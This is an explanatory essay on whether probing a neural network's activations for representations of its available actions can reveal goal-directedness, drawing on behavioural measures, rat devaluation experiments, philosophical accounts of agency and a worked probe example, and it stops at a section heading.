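# Detecting goal-directedness by probing for representations of available actions

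## What the proposal is and what it is meant to detect

Goal-directedness is the property of acting in ways that depend on, and tend to bring about, some outcome. AI safety researchers would like to be able to tell which neural networks have it. One proposal is to look inside a network for representations of the actions available to it at that moment, what each would lead to, and how they compare. An *option* here is an action available to a system in its present situation, whether or not the system takes it. (Reinforcement-learning researchers use the same word for a multi-step skill.) According to the proposal, if a network represents its options internally, that is evidence that it chooses between them and is therefore some kind of agent.

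Two chess programs face the same position and both move a knight to f5. The first listed the thirty or so legal moves, worked out the replies to each, scored the resulting positions and played the move with the best score. The second looked the position up in a table, where somebody had stored "knight to f5" beside it. The opponent cannot tell the programs apart, and further games will not help if the table covers every position that comes up. People who take goal-directedness to be a pattern in behaviour will say that either both programs are goal-directed or neither is. People who take it to be a matter of internal structure will want to see the code. With ordinary programs they can, and they will find that only the first program has a list of moves in memory. A neural network has no readable code of that kind.

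### Networks, activations and probes

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. The input, such as a chess position or a piece of text, is represented as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, often billions of them, by adjusting them until the outputs improve by some measure. It doesn't record what any of the weights are for.

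An *activation* is the vector of numbers that the network computes at a given layer and position while processing an input. The weights are the same for every input, so any information specific to the current situation, including which options are available, must appear in the activations.

A *policy* is the rule that maps a system's situation to its actions, usually written π(a | x), the probability of action a given input x. It describes only the system's input-output behavior. The two chess programs therefore have the same policy, at least over the positions in the table.

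A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations at some layer, labels each record with the property (such as whether there is a wall to the left), fits the classifier to part of the data and tests it on the rest. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, while it navigated small grid mazes one step at a time. Their probes recovered a coarse map from the activations, showing roughly where the agent and the goal square were. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Researchers test for use by *intervention*, in which they change the activations during a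 run and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

### What behaviour leaves open

An alternative to looking inside a system is to observe its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a formula. It uses a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A decision is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict the system's behaviour well by assuming it is optimising that function.

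MacDermott and colleagues' running example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. To turn the hypothesis into a prediction, they use a family of policies that pick each action with probability proportional to exp(β × utility). At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the probability of the better action approaches 1. The best fit for this mouse is β = ln 2, which makes it four times as likely to choose the cheese side as the other. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is −0.50 under that prediction and −0.69 under a coin toss. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way decision. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese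 gets the same score, because the formula measures how unlikely the performance is to be an accident, whether it is good or bad.

The policy is the only part of the system that enters this calculation, so the search program and the table must get the same score. This is the right result if goal-directedness is a pattern in behaviour; otherwise, the measure misses a relevant difference between them. MacDermott and colleagues also list two problems that arise on either view. First, the score depends heavily on which variables the researcher chooses to measure. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, given a rich enough class of utility functions, while a policy that pursues something nobody measured gets a misleadingly low score. Second, two almost identical policies can score very differently if they choose different actions at the first step and then spend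 their time in different regions of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues thought that working out the algorithm inside a network might avoid both problems, but in 2024 they judged behavioural methods more tractable.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. One of its examples is a maze with no cheese, where a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one looking for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores zero towards anything it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest score available, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. This example does not seem enough to support their conclusion, since zero is a reasonable score when nothing the mouse does makes a difference. Their objection about granularity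 is harder to answer. The mouse's goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and they point out that the same ambiguity troubles attempts to train a classifier to detect goals directly from activations. Probing for options avoids some of this problem, because there is a definite answer to which moves are available in a maze or on a chessboard, but often none to what the system wants.

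Then there is failure. A chess program that loses every game may be doing its best with poor abilities, or it may not be directed at winning at all. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring how much of its ability a system puts to use:

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀])

Here E[R] is the expected reward the system earns on a task, E[R₀] is what random actions would earn, and E[R*] is what the best policy within the system's own capabilities would earn. A score of 1 means the system fully uses those capabilities, and 0 means it does no better than random, so a weak system can score 1 on a task it does badly.

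To estimate E[R*], Everitt and colleagues tested language models on the parts of a task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random error, so measuring a block several times gave a better estimate than measuring it once. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a larger task, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. GPT-4o was close to perfect at building specified towers in isolation but no better than the other models when the building came at the end of a longer task. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their particular scores matter little now, but the finding that performance and goal-directedness can diverge remains relevant.

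The method tests only how directed a model is towards the goal in the prompt, a limitation Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. A model whose training also rewarded short answers might be pursuing brevity very effectively when it takes too few measurements.

False beliefs make it harder to infer a system's goal from its behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the customer's address. The drone's goal is fine, but someone who saw only the landing could not know that. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which an observer who is confident of what an animal wants can often infer what it believes from what it does. With AI systems, the observer often has only the actions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents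 from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived theoretical limits on how well behavioural data can predict what an agent will do in new environments, even assuming that a world model guides its actions.

The ambiguity arises in one of Arghal and colleagues' maze experiments, where they put a key in a maze that had no door for it to open. The language model reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were steps towards the key. Training may have given the model a tendency to collect keys, the model may have represented a door that was not there, or it may have moved towards the key because keys matter in many of the texts it was trained on. The moves are consistent with all three explanations. Evidence from inside the network about which paths it represented as open, and what it represented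 as lying at the end of them, would rule out at least some of these explanations.

### Could, would and should

In 2009 Anna Salamon described the sort of internal structure that a probe for options would be meant to detect, although she was writing about how to build an artificial agent, not how to inspect one. What she called a *Could/Would/Should algorithm* starts with a list of alternatives a₁, a₂, … aₙ, which it labels as actions it "could" take. It assigns each an expected payoff U(aᵢ), labelled as what "would" happen if it took that action. It then searches through the payoffs and carries out the action with the highest one. She contrasted such algorithms with evolution, rivers and thermostats, which bring about particular changes in the world but contain no explicit list of alternative actions.

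The definition puts few constraints on the list. Salamon noted that one could build such an algorithm around any made-up alternatives with made-up payoffs, so a system can satisfy the definition and still choose terribly. She also thought the word "would" needed explaining. A chess program is deterministic, so only one of the moves it lists will ever happen, and it is unclear what the program is calculating when it works out the payoffs of the others.

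Yudkowsky (2008) had already given a partial answer in *Possibility and Could-ness*, which traces the word "could" to search. Someone solving a maze on paper begins by collecting points they know how to reach from the start, before they know whether any of them leads to the exit. On this account, the feeling of "I can get there" consists of having such a point in the collection. On this reading, an option is a label inside a computation and doesn't need an alternative future to make it real. Researchers might therefore be able to find it by probing.

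Salamon's readers wanted to know what her definition of a Could/Would/Should algorithm excluded. One of them asked whether it must be physically possible to extract the alternatives from the system, and saw a problem with either meaning of "possible". If it means possible with existing technology, humans don't qualify, because nobody can read a person's candidate actions out of their brain. If it means possible in principle, even a pebble qualifies. By studying a pebble closely enough, you could learn the laws of physics and compute what the pebble would do in any circumstances. You could then say that it assigns zero value to everything except obeying those laws, which gives it both alternatives and payoffs. On this second reading, everything is a Could/Would/Should algorithm, so the term is useless.

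The reply replaced "extract" with "observe", so that a physical process in the system must itself represent the alternatives and the value of each. A chess computer has these representations, but in the pebble's case they exist only in the head of the person modelling it. The critic accepted this, provided somebody could specify which observations count as evidence that a system has considered alternatives.

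That condition is an early form of the probing question, and it raises the same problem as the pebble. A powerful enough probe can compute the legal moves itself from any accurate encoding of the board. The list of options is then in the probe, much as the pebble's alternatives were in the observer, and the network may encode only the positions of the pieces.

The same critic asked what a strong chess program would be doing if it were *not* comparing moves, and suggested one that computes its move directly from the arrangement of the pieces: bishop here, that many pawns there, so knight to this square. Rules like that would be worthless unless some earlier process had explored the game and compressed what it found. The critic suspected that people mostly work this way. A trained network fits the description at least as well, with training as the earlier process, and so strong play alone is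 poor evidence of a search going on inside. (Whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure is a question of its own, and an open one.)

### Four components

Sourbut later proposed a more general scheme, in which a *deliberation* is any part of a decision algorithm that combines three steps:

- Propose: S → Δ{X}
- Promote: S → {X} → {V}
- Act: {X × V} → A

S is the state the algorithm starts from. {X} is a non-empty collection of candidate proposals, and the Δ means that the proposing step may draw the collection at random. The promoting step takes the state and the candidates and gives each candidate a weight V, which in many systems is a plain number. Acting turns the weighted candidates into activity, A. Proposals can be single actions or larger things such as whole plans. The weights can come from scoring each candidate on its own or from ranking candidates against one another,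 as a sorting procedure does.

When there is exactly one candidate, promotion involves no choice, and Sourbut calls the result a *reaction*. Even a rock counts as a reaction, with its ordinary behavior as the single proposal. Sourbut accepts this breadth and uses the number of candidates to separate the interesting systems from the rest. This is useful for probing because it replaces a vague question about agency with the more tractable question of whether the network represents more than one thing it could do now.

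Salamon's payoff U(aᵢ) combines what an action leads to with how good that is. Sourbut's promotion step need not involve any prediction, so a network could favour a move simply because similar moves did well in training. Separating prediction from evaluation gives four components. *Options* are the actions that a system represents as open to it now. *Consequences* are what it represents as following from each option. *Evaluation* is a score or ranking over the options, and *selection* is the step by which that evaluation determines what the system does.

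| | Thermostat | Chess program with a stored table | Tree-search chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | None; each reading yields one setting | None; each position has one stored move | A list of the legal moves |
| Consequences | None | None | The board after each move and each reply |
| Evaluation | Compares the room with the target, not one action with another | None during play | A score for every move it follows up |
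| Selection | No choice; the reading fixes the switch | No choice; the program retrieves the move | Plays the move with the best score |

The thermostat only repeats the same reaction. It compares the present temperature with the target, and a carelessly designed probe might register that comparison as an evaluation of options. The thermostat still scores well on behavioural tests of goal-directedness, because the hypothesis that it is trying to keep the room near 20 degrees predicts its switching very accurately.

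The stored table also shows that finding many stored actions is not the same as finding options, which have to be present together as alternatives in the same situation. The table's file contains millions of moves, but each belongs to a different position, and there is only one for the position on the board. Whoever filled the table may well have compared moves, perhaps with a search program, but that choosing would have taken place before the game began.

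All four components can be read directly in the tree-search program. It generates the legal moves, plays each on a copy of the board, and does the same for the opponent's replies, to some depth. It then scores the final positions and passes the scores back up the tree, assuming that each side picks its best move at every turn. Finally, it plays the move with the highest score.

A system can also have some of these components without the others. A program that lists the legal moves and picks one at random has options but no evaluation. Another program could compute the score of every legal move and display the scores for spectators, but choose its own moves from a stored table. A probe would find options, consequences and evaluation in its memory, even though none of them affect which move it plays. Selection is the component that probing alone cannot establish, so researchers have to intervene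 on the system to test for it.

Evidence that a neural network represents its options has to come from activations before the output. These activations must distinguish the moves currently available from those that are not, and changing them must change what the network plays. The output is not sufficient evidence, although it resembles a list of scored options, because the designers fixed its layout before training and an untrained network has the same layout. A chess network commonly outputs one number for every conceivable move, including moves that are illegal in the current position, and a language model outputs one for every token, or piece of text, in its vocabulary.

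## Why representing alternatives might be a mark of agency

Suppose a probe finds the available moves in a network's activations, well before the output. Whether this is evidence that the network is an agent depends on what an agent is. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several definitions, and the finding would be strong evidence under some and no evidence under others. Psychologists have run the most experiments based on their definition, because they have long needed to find out why animals do things without being able to ask them.

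### Beliefs and desires in rats

A hungry rat may press a lever because it wants a food pellet and expects pressing to produce one. Or the sight of the lever may trigger pressing simply because food has followed pressing in the past. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, restate their 1990 standard for telling these cases apart. Under this standard, researchers should explain an animal's action by its mental states only if experiments show that the action is based on a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action causes it.

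The experiment for desire is *outcome devaluation*. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes a typical version:

1. In separate sessions, a rat learns to press one lever for food pellets and another for a sucrose solution.
2. The experimenter gives the rat free access to one of the rewards, say the pellets, until it has had enough.
3. The rat meets both levers together for the first time, and neither lever delivers anything.

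Typically, the rat now presses the sucrose lever more than the pellet lever.

The result is informative because the experimenter withholds the rewards in the last step. If pellets still came, a full rat could learn by trial and error that the pellet lever now brings something it doesn't enjoy, and gradually stop pressing. When no pellets come, it has to combine what it learned in training (this lever gives pellets) with its present lack of interest in them. A mere tendency to press at the sight of the lever contains no information about pellets, so eating pellets beforehand would not change it.

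*Contingency degradation* tests for belief. After the rat has learned to press the lever, pellets start arriving whether it presses or not. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains that animals then press less. The pellets are as good as before, so the drop suggests that the rat had learned that pressing produced them.

An animal can pass one test and fail the other. In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, rats given the drug MK-801 still adjusted to changes in the reward's value but seemed insensitive to whether their action produced the reward. One possible explanation is that, through Pavlovian learning, a signal for food attracts the animal, and attracts it less when the food loses its value. An animal could therefore respond to devaluation without any belief about what its action causes.

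Heyes and Dickinson also describe a pigeon whose behaviour fails their standard. A small visual stimulus had always come before food, and the bird pecked at it. The experimenters then changed the rule so that pecking cancelled the food. The pecking died away because the stimulus no longer signalled food. Once the bird stopped, food followed the stimulus again and the pecking returned. This full cycle happened twice in 40 trials. Their critics, Allen and Bekoff, suggested that an animal that still sometimes gets food might go on believing that approaching it works. Heyes and Dickinson replied that this doesn't fit the timing, because the pecking comes back after the bird has got food by *not* pecking.

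Negative results need more careful interpretation. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reports that rats trained to work for sucrose while hungry did not work harder for it when thirsty unless they had already drunk some while thirsty. They had to learn that sucrose was worth having in that state. The amount of training also affects the result. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, devaluation reduced lever-pressing after 16 training sessions, but not after two, eight or 31. This may matter for anyone who probes a network at only one stage of its training.

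Neither of Heyes and Dickinson's criteria mentions alternatives. A rat with only one lever can want pellets and believe that pressing the lever brings them. *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* (de Wit and Dickinson, 2009) describes two routes to such an action. On response-outcome accounts, the animal starts by considering possible responses. On outcome-response accounts, the thought of the goal calls to mind the action that obtained it before. *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming* notes that some theories include both routes, but only the response-outcome route needs anything like a list of options. Passing both tests is therefore good evidence that a rat represents consequences and evaluates them, but much weaker evidence that it represents options.

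### From rats to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does, while supervised learning trains it on examples with correct answers. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning does not. Both kinds of system learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs, which meets the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of the outputs. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search forward through a model of their environment are capable of something that deserves the name "action for reasons".

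The devaluation test shows what difference a model makes. Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning compares model-based learning to goal-directed behaviour and model-free learning to habit, as *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* recounts. A simple model-free agent in the rat's place keeps one number, Q, for each lever. After each press, it moves that number towards the reward r that it received:

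Q(lever) ← Q(lever) + α × (r − Q(lever))

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose both levers have always given a reward of 1, so both Q values are close to 1. Q(pellet lever) stays the same after the pellets lose their value, because the agent has not pressed that lever since. In the test neither lever gives a reward, so pressing either one lowers its Q value by the same rule, and the agent has no reason to favour the sucrose lever.

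A model-based agent stores which outcome each lever leads to, along with the current utility U of each outcome, and works out the value V of a lever when it needs it:

V(lever) = Σ P(outcome | lever) × U(outcome)

Once U(pellet) drops to 0, V(pellet lever) also drops to 0, before the agent has touched the lever again.

The model-free agent complicates the probing proposal. It has a number for each available action and picks the one with the highest number. A probe would find the options and an evaluation of each, and changing the numbers would change the choice. But the agent fails the devaluation test, because it does not represent what its actions lead to.

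### Having options and representing them

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, do include alternatives in their account. They treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees. The first is the capacity to represent features of the environment, the system's own state and "the array of possible behaviors available to it". The others are:

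- having goals or values and directing resources towards them
- assigning expected values to the available behaviours
- selecting and starting a behaviour, on the basis of those values or other criteria
- planning sequences of actions and monitoring oneself
- learning when results differ from expectations
- doing all of this more or less independently.

Represented options matter here because other capacities depend on them. A system that represents no available behaviours has nothing to assign expected values to.

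The account does not require every agent to represent alternatives, however. A sponge larva has only a precursor to a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it is some sort of agent. They take the same view of a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and switches itself on when the floor gets dusty. Finding represented options in a network would raise its score on one dimension of agency, but the network could still be a modest kind of agent if none were found.

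Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also treat possible actions as part of agency, but they mean the actions a system can actually take. Their three pillars of agency are intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, where affordances are the extent of a system's possible actions and so its capacity to bring about outcomes. They say that a person with locked-in syndrome, however intelligent, has zero affordances. Such a person can presumably imagine leaving the room, and a good enough brain scan might detect this, but imagining it adds nothing to their affordances. Conversely, connecting an AI system to the internet immediately widens its affordances without changing its weights, whether or not the system represents the new possibilities.

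Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires all three pillars, so developers can make a system safer by limiting what it is able to do. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would only estimate probabilities. Each question would have one correct answer, given the system's model of the world, leaving it no freedom to choose an output for its effects. An engineer would check affordances in this sense by examining the system's permissions and connections. A probe could still reveal a mismatch between what a system can do and what it represents itself as able to do. For example, developers would want to know if a network represented sending email as an available action when they thought they had blocked it.

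### Changing the world instead of looking inside

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is very good at blocking water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

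Their main example is a mouse on ice. It starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, 0.30. If the experimenter changes q to 0.1, the two figures swap and a mouse that is after the cheese should start choosing left. The experimenter can also leave the cheese alone and make the ice so slippery that p = 0.25. The figures swap again, because setting off to the left is now the best way to end up on the right. A mouse that always heads towards the usual place of the cheese would adapt to the first change but not to the second.

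The experimenter only needs to control the ice and the cheese and record which way the mouse goes. From this record, the experimenter can tell that the mouse's choices depend on their consequences, but not whether it compares left with right internally. The mouse must also have a chance to discover the change, so Kenton and colleagues let it learn over repeated trials and measure its behaviour once the learning has settled. This makes their test easier to pass than outcome devaluation without rewards, because the model-free agent with one number per lever could relearn the numbers.

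Because an agent must adapt when the effects of its actions change, a trained network may not count as one. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* counts as an agent. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues classify the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer changes after training. Probing studies usually examine networks with fixed weights. Such a network could represent every available move and its usual effect, yet fail to adapt when the effects changed. But some networks can learn of a change through their input. A language model that read "the left button now moves you right", and pressed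 the other button as a result, would seem to satisfy the definition without any change to its weights.

Dennett's *intentional stance* requires even less. The beliefs and goals that help us predict a system need not match any particular item inside it. He gives the example of a chess program that, according to a rival's designer, "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, but the program contained no explicit rule to bring the queen out early. If Dennett is right, failing to find represented options with a probe is not evidence against agency.

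This view is attractive because we attribute goals to other people and to animals without inspecting their brains. Critics object that it is too easy to satisfy. Heyes and Dickinson complain that even sunflowers turning to the light invite explanations in terms of beliefs and desires, and they think researchers need to specify when such explanations are unacceptable. In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski argue that we can't explain how agents learn from mistakes, or why some of their actions fail, unless they misrepresented something and the misrepresentation had effects. For instance, the drone that put a pizza down in traffic did so because a map it used had a wrong label.

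Shea's April 2026 post *Representation and Agency* raises a difficulty for those who look for real internal representations. Views based on behaviour build in some coherence, because they attribute a goal only when behaviour is fairly consistent. But a system could represent goals and actions internally and still undermine what it was trying to achieve a moment before. Shea argues that an account of agency based on internal representations should therefore include mechanisms that keep the system's goals in a stable balance. Finding well-formed options and scores in the activations for a single decision doesn't show whether the network has such mechanisms.

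### What counts as an option

Decision theory seems at first to give the strongest support to represented options. In one standard version, a rational agent chooses the option X with the highest expected utility:

EU(X) = Σ U(O) × Cr(O | X)

The sum runs over possible outcomes O, and Cr is the agent's credence, or degree of belief. We can apply the formula only once we have a list of options, and *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz, 2020) shows that it is surprisingly hard to say what belongs on that list.

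Suppose a shrub's berries are blueberries, but you think there is a 60% chance that they are poisonous tutsan berries. Say that eating a blueberry is worth +1, being ill −10 and eating nothing 0. The option "eat a berry from this shrub" has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−10) = −5.6, so you should leave the berries alone. The option "eat a blueberry" has an expected utility of +1, because blueberries aren't poisonous. Both phrases describe the same act, but the second assumes you know what kind of berry it is. A researcher who labels a network's actions by their true effects can make the same mistake. If a network does not know which square is safe, even a perfectly rational version of it would not represent "step onto the safe square" as one of its options.

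Options may also be too fine-grained to describe. Schwarz borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which a marksman adjusts his aim to the wind and the quality of his rifle. The marksman is in effect choosing between thousands of configurations of his joints, which he controls voluntarily but does not think of in those terms.

Schwarz's solution is clearest for a robot. Its decision module can send a motor command that normally moves it left, but something such as a glass wall blocks it with probability 0.2, so "move left" is not quite one of its options. Schwarz suggests representing each command by a primitive tag that doesn't describe what the command does. A *transition model* links the tag to its effects by giving the probability of each new state after each action. Here, the robot moves left with probability 0.8 and stays put with probability 0.2. If it learns that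 the floor is probably slippery, those figures might both change to 0.5, while the tag stays the same. A probe for "left" could be detecting either the command or the expected movement, and testing the robot on slippery floors would help show which.

Agents can also be wrong about what they can do. Suppose an agent thinks its options are A and B, when they are really A and C, and both B and C are better than A. It seems wrong to recommend C, which the agent doesn't know about, or B, which it cannot do. In another of Schwarz's cases, a demon will strike you down if you are about to decide to turn left. You still represent turning left as an option, although you cannot choose it. Schwarz sets such cases aside by restricting decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions.

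These mistakes are useful for probing. If a probe classifies a blocked move as open and the network then tries to make it, the probe is probably decoding the network's own representation of its options rather than computing the legal moves itself. However, Schwarz's model does not imply that every agent must contain a readable list of options. He presents it as an idealised, high-level model of choice, and he rejects the idea that real people consciously calculate the expected utility of everything they could do.

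### When "could" and "should" are the same state

The psychologist James Gibson coined the word *affordance* for what an environment offers an animal. For example, a doorway offers passage to any animal narrow enough to fit, whether or not anyone notices it. Gibson held that animals perceive affordances directly, without inferring them from an internal model. If so, an animal can respond to what it could do without representing a list of options internally.

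The philosopher Ruth Millikan thought that the simplest inner representations describe the world and direct behaviour at the same time. She called them *pushmi-pullyu* representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. For example, a hen's food call means both that food is here and that her chicks should come and eat it. The chicks don't receive a separate message about the facts to evaluate before they decide.

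If neural networks have pushmi-pullyu states, the division into options, evaluation and selection may not fit them well. A Could/Would/Should algorithm keeps its list of possible actions separate from its choice between them. In a network with pushmi-pullyu states, the activity that marks a corridor as open might also make the network more likely to enter it. A probe for "left is open" and another for "the network will go left" would then find much the same pattern. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs situations in which an action is available but unattractive, such as an open corridor that leads to a dead end.

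Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, sets a stricter standard for counting states that direct behaviour as representations. She starts from the philosopher William Ramsey's argument that reliably responding to something is not enough to represent it. The immune system responds to infections, but we would not say its function is to represent them. Some philosophers think Ramsey dismisses such detectors too quickly. Ward takes no side on detectors, but makes a parallel point about *triggers*, her term for states that reliably bring about a specific behaviour. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, it makes a muscle more likely to contract, but it does not represent the command to contract. On her account, a state represents an instruction only if it can help to bring about an outcome through different behaviours.

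Suppose that a probe finds activity that accompanies an available left turn, and that adding more of it makes the network turn left. The activity might still only detect that the turn is available and trigger it. A further experiment, based on Ward's standard, would block the left turn and check whether the same activity gets the network to the same place by another path. Activity tied only to turning left would fail this test, while activity directed at reaching the exit could pass.

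### What a probe should find on each account

| Account | Are represented options necessary? | What to look for in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Heyes and Dickinson | No; a belief about one action is enough | The action's outcome and its current value, which should change after devaluation without new trials |
| Butlin | Not for minimal agency | For action for reasons, the predicted results of actions in a forward search |
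| Chai and Railton | Not for every agent, but they raise its profile | Available behaviours, with an expected value for each |
| Bengio and colleagues | No; what counts is the actions the system really has | No particular activations; check the system's access to the world |
| Kenton and colleagues | No | No particular activations; change what actions do and see whether the policy adapts |
| Dennett | No | No particular activations; see whether attributing goals predicts behaviour |
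| Schwarz | Yes, within an idealised model | A distinct state for each command, linked to its likely effects |
| Gibson | No | Sensitivity to what the surroundings allow, with no need for an inner list |
| Millikan | Not as a separate list | States that mark an action as open and promote it at the same time |
| Ward | No; her account concerns directive states | States that lead to the same outcome through different behaviours |

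These accounts could lead to opposite conclusions about the same network. A network that represents every legal move and a value for each, but keeps playing the same way after being told that the rules have changed, would do well on several of Chai and Railton's dimensions but fail Kenton and colleagues' test. A network that adapted to the new rules at once would pass that test even if no probe could find representations of its options.

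## How a probe for available actions works and what it can show

Most of these accounts imply something about what a network represents, and researchers usually start checking this with a probe. To look for representations of available actions, they label each recorded activation vector h with the actions available when it was recorded, then train the probe to predict these labels from h.

The network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained and tested. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the probe is a tool for the researcher and has no effect on the network's behaviour. If the situations are squares in mazes, testing on whole mazes that were not used to train the probe is safer, because neighbouring squares in the same maze may have almost the same activations.

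### A worked example

Several actions can be available at once, so the probe gives a separate yes-or-no estimate for each action a:

p(a is available | h) = sigmoid(w_a · h + b_a)

Here w_a is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b_a is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, then adds the results and b_a to get a score z. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns z into a probability. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a probe as a flat surface that divides the space of activations in two. A probe for four moves has four of these surfaces, each with "available" on one side and "unavailable" on the other.

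Training adjusts the weights and constants to reduce the loss:

L = −Σ [y_a × log p_a + (1 − y_a) × log(1 − p_a)]

The sum runs over the actions, and y_a is 1 if action a is available and 0 if it isn't. The loss is small when the probe gives high probabilities to available actions and low ones to the rest.

Suppose an agent stands in a maze square with walls above it and to its right, and its activation vector is h = (2, −1, 1). The numbers in this example are invented, and a real activation vector would have hundreds or thousands of entries.

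| Move | Available? | w_a | b_a | Score | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | No | (−1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Down | Yes | (1, 0, 1) | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Left | Yes | (0, −1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Right | No | (0, 1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

With a threshold of 0.5 for "available", the probe classifies all four moves correctly. The total loss is 0.60, and about half of it comes from the move to the right, where the probe is least certain. The probabilities add up to 2.15, which is fine because each is the probability that a particular move is available, and several moves can be available at once. A probe whose probabilities had to add up to 1 would suit a question with a single answer, such as which move the agent will make next.

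### Four different targets

Suppose that the agent goes left from this square and then down twice to reach its goal, while the corridor below the square is a dead end. Researchers could probe the same activations for four things:

- the available actions, which are down and left
- the next action, which is left
- the later actions, which are down and down again
- the effect of an action, for instance that going down now leads into the dead end.

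Readers can easily mistake success on one of these targets for success on another. A probe for the next action should do well on almost any network, including the stored-table chess program, if it uses a late enough layer, because the network has to compute its move before producing it. Decoding later actions is more interesting, but if the agent nearly always goes down after going left, a probe could predict "down" from "left" alone. Only the first target corresponds to options, and only the last to consequences.

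Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, used separate probes for available actions and for the effects of actions. They trained a language model, Gemma 2 9B, to write plans for stacking blocks and delivering packages. They stopped its plans at a random step, listed every possible next action, valid or not, and added each in turn to the unfinished plan. Some probes predicted from the model's activations whether the added action was valid. Others predicted which facts would hold after it, such as whether the robot arm was empty. The validity probes were almost perfect from the middle layers on. The effect probes predicted perfectly whether the arm was empty, but predicted poorly which block was on which.

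Emami and colleagues recorded the model's activations after it had processed each candidate action. Their result therefore shows that the model distinguishes valid from invalid actions it is given. To test whether a model represents several alternatives while it is choosing, researchers need activations from before any candidate appears, as in the maze example.

### Why the system's own choices make poor labels

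The easiest labels to collect are the actions the system took. In the maze example, this would mean labelling left as 1 and the other three moves as 0. Down, which leads into an open corridor, would then have the same label as up, which leads into a wall, and the loss would penalise the probe for telling them apart.

Collecting more data doesn't solve this. A probe trained on such labels can at best learn how likely the network is to take each action, given h. If the network never enters dead ends, that probability is zero for both an open dead end and a wall. A network that sometimes moves at random would take more of its available actions, but the actions it consistently avoids would still be missing from the data. Researchers therefore have to get their labels from the rules of the environment or by trying every action in a copy of it.

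### Baseline probes

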